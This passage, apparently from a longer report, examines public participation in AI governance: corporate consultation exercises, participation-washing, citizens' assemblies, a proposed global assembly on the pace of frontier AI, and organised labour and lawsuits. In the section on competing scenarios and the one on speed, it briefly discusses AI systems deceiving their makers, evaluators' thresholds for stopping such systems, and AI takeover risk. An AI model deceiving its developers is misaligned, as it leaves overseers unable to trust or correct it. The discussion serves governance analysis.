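All these exercises concerned how a model or product should behave once a company had decided to build it. Participants could influence its tone, what it refuses to do, how much it adapts to each user, and how it treats controversial subjects. No company asked them whether to build a more capable model, how quickly to build it, or who should receive the profits.

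The companies have been fairly open about the limited scope of these exercises. When OpenAI launched its grants, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that they covered only model behaviour, although OpenAI recognised that usage guidelines and AI's economic impact could also benefit from democratic oversight. Huang and colleagues write that their method does not address decisions about how a company is organised or governed, and could do harm by distracting people from those decisions.

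OpenAI also limits the public's influence over how its models behave. It states that it is less likely to adopt a public proposal the higher the proposal would apply in the Model Spec's ranking of rules. The rules at the top, which OpenAI sets for everyone, override the preferences of the businesses and individuals who use its models. The public therefore has most influence over the defaults that users could often change themselves.

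A few participants tried to raise more political questions than how a chatbot should behave. One statement submitted to Anthropic's exercise proposed that people with a criminal record should not be allowed to use AI, which concerns who should have access to the technology. The moderators removed it before the vote, under criteria they had set in advance. A principle for choosing between two answers could not have enforced it anyway, because the format could only take in opinions that a model can act on while answering a question.

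Anthropic's 81,000 interviews come closest to public input on the future of advanced AI, because interviewees could talk about losing their jobs or about machines more intelligent than humans, but they had no decision to make. In the grants programme, a clause calling for policies to be updated regularly as AI becomes more capable had 85% support on average. The clause would commit a company to revise its rules, but not to slow AI development.

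None of these exercises asked the public how fast AI should be developed. The heads of the four largest laboratories reversed their own position on this in September 2026, when they called for slower development. A company could ask the public, for example, "Should we hold back our next model for six months so that outsiders can test it, even if a competitor releases one first?" That question is at least as clear as many of the statements on Polis, and a thousand people could discuss it after a day of briefing.

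Companies may not be the right bodies to consult the public on some questions. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review article, discusses the US military's use of Claude to help identify targets during its strikes on Iran in March 2026. It credits Anthropic with resisting the government more forcefully than any other large AI company had, but argues that legislatures, treaties and the public should decide whether AI may choose bombing targets, so that the answer does not depend on one chief executive's courage. A vote among Claude's users would not solve this problem either, because the people being bombed would have no say.

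### Participation-washing

Participation-washing means consulting people to look legitimate without giving up any power. It is the corporate counterpart of the "citizenwashing" that Petit and Oleart saw in government-run panels in Brussels. It can happen without anyone lying. A company can sincerely consult a thousand people, publish what they said, adopt the suggestions that require it to give up nothing, and end up with a stronger claim to speak for the public.

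The records contain much that critics can cite. OpenAI opened its 2025 report by saying that no single institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, then described how its own internal review made the final choice. It also admits that its reliance on automated steps may weaken the legitimacy of the result. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their exercise could be used to justify a model's principles on the grounds of democratic legitimacy, and they do not claim that their participants spoke for the American public.

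The organisers argue in their defence that a narrow question with a real effect is worth more than a broad one with none. The Collective Intelligence Project considers public input into model behaviour crucial because these systems will shape how people work and communicate on a mass scale. A disabled person who uses Claude every day may gain more from one principle about accessibility than from all nine messages of the Belgian panel, which discussed global AI agreements and received the prime minister's thanks. A narrow question also helped the British workshops on nanomedicine.

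The defence holds only where the public's input had a real effect. For Anthropic, the defence rests on one principle in 2024, and for OpenAI, mainly on clearer wording for something the rules already allowed. It also supports only the claim that the public helped to shape a chatbot. It does not support a company citing the same exercise as evidence that the public has a say in the future of AI, because nobody was offered that influence.

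OpenAI explained why it had rejected two popular proposals and released the underlying data so that others could check how it had interpreted the responses. Most governments in this field have not done this. A company that only wanted praise could have left out the rejections. However, OpenAI had no obligation to explain them and is free not to do so next time.

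## Proposals for offsetting developers' influence, tested against the evidence

Most proposals for giving the public more influence over advanced AI would limit the freedom of companies and governments to choose what to ask the public and whether to respond. Nobody has tried any of these proposals on a decision about how fast AI should advance, so the evidence comes from smaller decisions and other fields.

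### Letting citizens set the question

The European Commission asked 150 citizens what should guide the development of virtual worlds, a question that gave them no obvious way to say they didn't want any. One way to prevent this is to have one group of citizens choose the question and another answer it.

The German-speaking Community of Belgium, a region of about 80,000 people with its own parliament, set up such a system in 2019. A Citizens' Council of 24 people, chosen by lot, serves for 18 months. It picks a subject and convenes an assembly of 25 to 50 other residents, also chosen by lot, to discuss it. Politicians can suggest subjects, but the Council decides. Its choices have included nursing care, inclusive schooling and housing.

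When a citizens' group chooses its own subject, authorities may not listen. The Swiss assembly on AI largely set its own agenda, and no authority had promised to respond. East Belgium avoids this problem because the law commits parliament to responding before the subject is chosen. A national parliament could commit in the same way to answering one question from citizens about AI each year. Governments would probably resist, because citizens might ask whether companies should be building more capable systems at all.

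An easier but weaker option is to let members rewrite the commissioner's question on their first day and have the organisers publish both questions. In Snohomish County, the members who cared about data centres could then have put the subject to a vote instead of writing their recommendations outside the sessions.

### Competing accounts of the future

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore criticises two widely discussed scenarios for leaving decisions to a few people. She thinks *AI 2027* treats the public as a population to protect. "Europe 2031", published in June 2026, gave Europe until the end of that summer to change its AI policy or face irrelevance. In her reading, it treats the public as an audience to mobilise behind a plan that officials and executives have already made.

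Public money could fund scenarios written by people outside the AI developers. A nurses' union or a group of African universities, for example, could get a grant and some technical help, and panels would read their scenarios alongside the developers'. Denmark's housing workshops are the nearest precedent, but the same organisers wrote all four scenarios, so the workshops didn't test what happens when rivals write their own.

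Whoever awards the grants would have much the same power as the organisers who chose the speakers in Brussels. Giving every scenario equal space could also make a far-fetched future look as likely as a well-supported one. Splitting a scenario into separate claims reduces this second problem, because factual claims can then be checked and competing views kept for choices about values. The table splits five turning points in *AI 2027* this way.

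| Turning point | Type | What someone has to answer | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over most of a company's AI research, and progress speeds up | Forecast | How much faster does the research go? | Researchers and independent evaluators, using company records |
| The company keeps its strongest system for its own research | Value choice | May a company privately use a system it considers too dangerous to release? | The legislature, advised by a citizens' assembly |
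| China steals a copy of one system | Forecast | Could a foreign state get past the company's security? | Security specialists |
| Researchers find signs that the newest system is deceiving them | Forecast | How likely is it that the system has goals of its own? | Evaluators who don't depend on the company |
| A small committee votes on whether to carry on | Value choice | How much risk is worth taking for how much speed? | The elected government, within limits that an assembly proposed beforehand |

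We can already compare the first forecast with events. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) reports that the evaluator METR found Anthropic's models improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because AI was doing more of the work. A citizens' assembly could not contribute to that measurement.

In the scenario, the committee both interprets the evidence of deception and decides how much danger to accept. Those tasks could go to different people. Suppose an assembly had recommended, and parliament had agreed, that a company must stop using any system that evaluators think has more than a 5% chance of deliberately deceiving its makers. If the evaluators' estimates range from 10% to 40%, they can go on arguing about the number, but the company has to stop. (These figures are invented.)

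The separation fails if the estimates range from 2% to 20%, because somebody then has to decide whose estimate counts, and that decision depends partly on how cautious they want to be. The forecast about theft also depends on the company's choices, since it can make theft less likely by spending more on security or delaying its research. An assembly could still settle some of this in advance, for example by requiring the company to stop if any of three named evaluators puts the chance above the limit.

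### A duty to reply

A legal duty to reply would require an authority to answer each recommendation by a deadline and give reasons for each refusal. In East Belgium, politicians discuss the recommendations with the assembly's members in public and explain which ones they will and won't carry out. The Citizens' Council then monitors what happens. The Brussels regional parliament went further in 2021, when it put 15 of its members in a group with 45 residents chosen by lot to discuss 5G mobile networks. As a result, some of the politicians who had to answer the recommendations had heard the arguments for them.

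These systems guarantee consideration, which most of the assemblies on AI did not get, but not influence. A government can still accept only the recommendations it likes, and it can describe its existing plans as a response, much as Berlin's did.

A better rule would make the authority file its current plans before the assembly meets and publish them with its reply. Anyone could then see which measures were new. An authority might file an unambitious plan to appear generous later, but officials would at least have to omit their real plans from a written record, and a court or an auditor might discover the omission.

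A parliament could impose the same duty on large AI companies, perhaps with 60 days to answer an official assembly. A company would have to explain publicly why it was carrying on, though it would not have to slow down. Its answers would also produce the record of earlier intentions that researchers have lacked in nearly every case so far. Companies might move to escape the duty, and *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) lists this kind of jurisdiction shopping among the main obstacles to democratic control of AI. Companies are unlikely to move just to avoid the expense of answering letters, though they might if they had to obey them.

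### Citizens' bodies that last

A temporary assembly disbands just as the government starts to respond. A standing body can check what the government did and complain, and it doesn't need a new budget and political decision each time.

Paris has had a permanent assembly of 100 residents since 2021. Its members can write a bill and have the city council vote on it, and in July 2024 the council adopted one containing about 20 measures on homelessness. This power is stronger than a duty to reply, because the citizens write the text. But the city's left-wing majority was presumably glad to act on homelessness, and a city can often carry out such measures itself. The vote doesn't show how the council would treat a bill it disliked.

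Claudia Chwalisz advised on the design of the assembly, which she discusses in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. An independent comparison of the bill with the city's earlier homelessness plans would help show what the assembly's members added.

Permanence also depends on politicians. The Danish Board of Technology lost its status as a public body after 26 years, and a parliament that creates a citizens' council can usually abolish it with another vote. East Belgium and Paris are small authorities with no power over the companies that build frontier AI.

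Existing assemblies could still take on parts of the subject. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) suggested a commissioning body that would pay them to consider AI, so that a standing climate assembly, for example, might examine the energy use of data centres. This would be cheaper than setting up a new assembly, and the existing one would already have a relationship with the officials who had to reply.

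### A global assembly on the pace of AI

On 23 September 2026, eleven days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Landemore and Audrey Tang proposed that a global citizens' assembly help set the pace of frontier AI. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) starts from the fact that the heads of the laboratories had agreed to slow down but could not simply do so. It describes a race among American companies inside a larger race between the United States and China. "If we slow down, China wins" is the main argument against binding rules at home, so ending the international race would remove the companies' best excuse for the domestic one.

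Landemore and Tang think this is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is what many people would call it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the others do. The stag hunt comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which a group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and the stag then escapes. Every hunter prefers the stag and leaves only after losing confidence that the others will stay.

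In this stag hunt, the stag, or the reward for cooperating, is frontier AI development slow enough to make AI safe. The hare, which a laboratory can get alone, is a temporary lead. Hypothetical payoffs for one laboratory show how much depends on trust.

| | All rivals slow down | At least one rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This laboratory slows down | 10 | 0 |
| This laboratory races | 6 | 4 |

Let p be the chance that every rival slows down. Slowing down is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 6p + 4(1 − p), so slowing down is better when

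10p > 6p + 4(1 − p), which means p > 0.5.

Suppose the laboratory has three rivals and thinks each of them, independently, has a 75% chance of keeping its word. The chance that all three do is 0.75³, or 42%, so the laboratory races, even though everyone would be better off slowing down. If good evidence raises its confidence in each rival to 90%, the chance that all three keep their word rises to 73%, and the laboratory voluntarily slows down.

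Landemore and Tang therefore want assurance instead of a world regulator, which they say requires verification and a witness whom every party finds credible. As a start on verification, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so the evaluators could report whether a laboratory was keeping to its pace. But the laboratories hire these evaluators and define the risk thresholds themselves, so rival companies have little reason to trust the result and rival governments have even less.

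A citizens' assembly would serve as the witness. It would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both the laboratories and national governments, so its members would hold no shares in OpenAI and no post in a ministry. On this reasoning, the assembly would provide the independence missing from the evaluators' technical findings. It would also give people outside the two leading countries a say in how much time should go to safety.

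The case is strongest for the domestic race. Four companies publicly said they wanted a slower pace, as we would expect if they preferred slowing down together to racing. The case is weaker for the international race, because the game changes if one player values the lead more. If racing while the others slow down is worth 12 instead of 6, racing is better at every value of p, and assurance doesn't help. President Trump seems to see it this way. He told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*).

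The assembly's independence would also be hard to establish. A group of 100 people that mirrored the world's population would have about 17 members from China and four from the United States. American officials might object to those numbers, and others might wonder whether the Chinese members could speak freely. The assembly also would not know about anything the evaluators had missed, such as a secret training run.

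Access to the evaluators' findings would be useful even without a global assembly. Companies will object that the findings contain trade secrets and could help attackers. But ordinary people already hear confidential evidence on American grand juries, whose members are bound to secrecy. A grand jury hears mainly what the prosecutor chooses to present, however, and it seldom refuses to indict. To avoid relying on one side's evidence in the same way, an assembly would need the right to call its own evaluators. It would also need the right to publish a conclusion without the sensitive details.

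OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building an industry-funded body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. They modelled it on the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, points out that the brokers' system works because a federal agency oversees it, while the new authority has no such overseer. A citizens' panel with a right to see the authority's reports would be a modest addition, but it could not replace a regulator with the power to punish.

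### A citizens' track at the United Nations

In early 2024, Landemore hoped that a United Nations summit that September would launch a permanent global citizens' assembly. Governments instead agreed on a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for states and invited organisations, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. The Citizens' Track campaign now wants to connect that forum to public discussions around the world.

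The official process would have "docking points" where it must take in the results of public deliberation. Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, suggests letting citizens contribute to the agenda beforehand, giving them slots in the main sessions, and tracking afterwards how their contributions shaped the discussion. The campaign also wants affected communities to help check whether governments keep any commitments they make. Local groups would hold their own assemblies, and a global assembly would take up the questions that need a common answer.

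The campaign's case book describes more than 80 participatory exercises on AI from the past five years, with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026). But governments in Geneva already had plenty of reports, and it is unclear whether reading these would lead them to act differently.

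The campaign's most encouraging precedent is a national exercise from 2025, when England's education ministry commissioned classroom discussions of generative AI. Over six weeks, teachers used a toolkit to collect the views of more than 1,000 students, who stressed the importance of their relationships with teachers. Davies reports that this led to changes in the government's standards for AI in schools. The exercise had the conditions that helped earlier panels, since the ministry had ordered it and could act on the results. But the account comes from an organisation involved in the project, and confirming how much the students changed the standards would require an earlier draft of them.

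The global precedent is weaker evidence of influence. A climate assembly linked to the COP30 summit in Brazil brought together 100 people chosen by lot, who spent more than 40 hours learning about the subject and then made recommendations. Davies cites it to show that such a group can connect to global negotiations, but doesn't identify anything in the summit's outcome that the assembly changed.

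The Dialogue has little power to pass on. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) notes that including every country gives the forum legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than the lowest common denominator. DemocracyNext's *AI Localism paper* doubts that a global assembly is the best use of effort and argues for local and regional engagement. The campaign's answer is to do both, and on 4 September it reported work on a toolkit for community assemblies. These assemblies could influence a school or a county even if the United Nations ignored them.

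The next Dialogue takes place in New York on 3–4 May 2027. A first test would be whether even one assembly's recommendations receive a written reply. The campaign's supporters have an interest in judging the result generously, because some of them run such processes for a living. One of these, Missions Publiques, helped to organise both Brussels panels.

### Speed and knowledge

An assembly is of little use if it reports after a company has released its next three models. Kornbluh quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, who warned in late 2026 of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to twelve months. Snohomish County took about ten months to go from the first radio report to a set of recommendations, even though these covered only rules for its own offices.

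Most of that time went on setting up the assembly, whose members met for only three weekends. A standing body with members already in place could have started much sooner. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes using assemblies before an emergency, to set the limits within which officials may act quickly, and again afterwards, to judge whether they acted legitimately. The 5% rule for deceptive systems would work this way. It doesn't help with a danger nobody thought of, but laws have the same limitation.

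Landemore proposes a more drastic approach, starting with a consultation through the big AI chatbots, because ChatGPT and Meta AI each have about a billion monthly users and Google's Gemini has more than 900 million. AI models would combine the answers into a draft "constitution" for AI within months. Participants in live online discussions would then test and correct it, and local and national assemblies would follow, ideally with referendums. A final global assembly could amend or replace the earlier drafts, but the first draft would be available if time ran out before then.

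This solves the problem of speed by giving the first and perhaps only stage to the companies whose influence participation was meant to offset. The draft would also leave out people who don't use AI. Landemore cites an *Economist* investigation of 25 leading models, some of which scored as more secular or individualist than any of the 88 societies in a world survey. She replies that many early constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected them. The US constitution did not guarantee women the vote until 1920, more than 130 years after it took effect. A consultation justified only by the concern that time may be short can't rely on so slow a remedy. It could also easily be used for participation-washing.

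DemocracyNext's *AI governance* responds to the objection that deliberation is slow by arguing that it may usefully slow things down "just enough" to reach safe and legitimate decisions. That is true only if somebody stops development while the assembly meets, because otherwise deliberation delays only the rules and not the technology.

Lack of technical knowledge is a smaller problem for questions about acceptable risk. The Danish panels questioned specialists competently on gene technology and environmental economics. In 2023 a People's Panel on AI followed Britain's AI Safety Summit for four days, questioned experts who had attended it, and produced its own recommendations. But panelists' competence depends heavily on their briefing, as the confusion on the EU's virtual worlds panel showed.

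The case is harder when experts disagree about the facts. A panel asked whether a model is deceiving its makers would have to decide which evaluator to believe, and might choose the most confident or charming one. Legislators face the same difficulty, with less time to listen. The audit of *AI 2027* suggests asking both groups how to act when evaluators disagree, rather than whether the model is deceptive.

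### Whom the members answer to

The philosopher Cristina Lafont makes a different objection in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). An assembly resembles the population when it first meets, but its members then spend several weekends hearing evidence and may change their minds, while everyone else carries on as before. If the assembly's conclusion became law, the rest of the population would have to defer blindly to people whose reasoning they hadn't followed and whom they couldn't vote out. The members' initial resemblance to the population gives other people no reason to think they would have reached the same conclusion themselves.

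Many Republican participants in the Dallas experiment changed their minds about refugees in one weekend, which shows how large this gap can be. A Republican who had stayed home could reasonably have said that those participants no longer represented him.

Lafont would keep such groups and use them to challenge existing policy, draw attention to neglected subjects and start wider public debate. An advisory assembly with a right to a reply fits this role because the decision stays with elected politicians, whom voters can remove. Landemore's referendums would also answer part of the objection by letting everyone vote on the assembly's proposals.

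For a global assembly, the objection applies most to setting the pace. There is no world electorate to overrule the members, and a pause they recommended might delay a medicine for people who had never heard of the assembly. Acting as a witness is easier to justify, because the members would be reporting whether companies had kept their own promises.

### Who would comply

Nothing obliges a company or a government to do what an assembly recommends. Landemore compares her proposed constitution for AI to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Courts cannot enforce the Declaration directly, but governments and campaigners cite it. She expects those who refuse to take part to lose reputation, access to joint safety research and favourable supplies of chips. She admits that many governments violate the Declaration every day.

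Loss of reputation may matter to a company that wants customers and staff. The threat over chips is less convincing, because the United States controls much of the supply and would be one of the main countries that needed persuading. The Declaration also took decades to become influential, and people who fear advanced AI say they don't have that long.

In the United States, a company that paused development on an assembly's recommendation could get into trouble with the government. Austin reports that Trump warned the leading developers that slowing down could bring "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" to bear on them. In late September their leaders signed a voluntary accord at the White House that approves regular meetings on safety standards. The next morning, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission disclosed an investigation into several of the companies that had signed. Austin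 thinks this leaves the administration free to approve the cooperation it likes and punish the rest.

The president must already have plenty of information about public opinion. Hendrix counts five national polls in 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Austin cites another poll in which 86% favoured independent safety standards even if they slowed development. An assembly could say how long a pause should last and who should be exempt, which a poll can't easily do, but it would be giving those details to a government that has already rejected the main idea.

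### Strikes, lawsuits and votes

Some critics conclude that power lies outside invited discussion. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on random selection and deliberation, and should study lasting publics and how they shape collective behaviour. A union or a church continues after a meeting ends, and its members can act together if a government ignores them.

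Evidence from earlier technologies supports this view. In Denmark, a "green" majority in parliament restricted GM organisms before the first consensus conference met. In Austria, the movement against a finished nuclear plant won a referendum in 1978 with just over 50% of the vote. No panel in these cases changed a decision of that size.

Organised groups have also won concessions on AI itself. American film and television actors went on strike for 118 days in 2023, and their new contract required studios to get performers' consent and pay them before using digital replicas. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Neither result limits how capable AI becomes, but both made companies concede something they would not have given up after a weekend meeting with 40 citizens.

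The actors' union also endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), along with a national teachers' union, the technology institute of the main American union federation, religious groups and campaigners for a pause. People inside the industry may have more direct leverage. Landemore and Tang report that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to back an international slowdown. A company can ignore a petition more easily than a strike by its researchers, although the threat of a strike will weaken as AI does more of the research.

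Organised power does not protect everyone. Actors could bargain over digital replicas because studios needed them on set, but future patients have no union, and nobody can strike on behalf of people in countries where AI companies employ almost no one. Large groups can also misjudge what their members want, or protect them at other people's expense. Random selection reaches some of the people these groups miss.

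The two approaches can work together. In France, scrutiny from campaigners and journalists probably helped the climate convention. The declaration's endorsers include the Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America, which are unlikely to agree on every detail of a law. If an assembly recommended six months of outside testing for new frontier models, with an exemption for medical research, both groups could campaign for that measure even though neither had written it. Voters could then ask members of Congress how they had voted on it.
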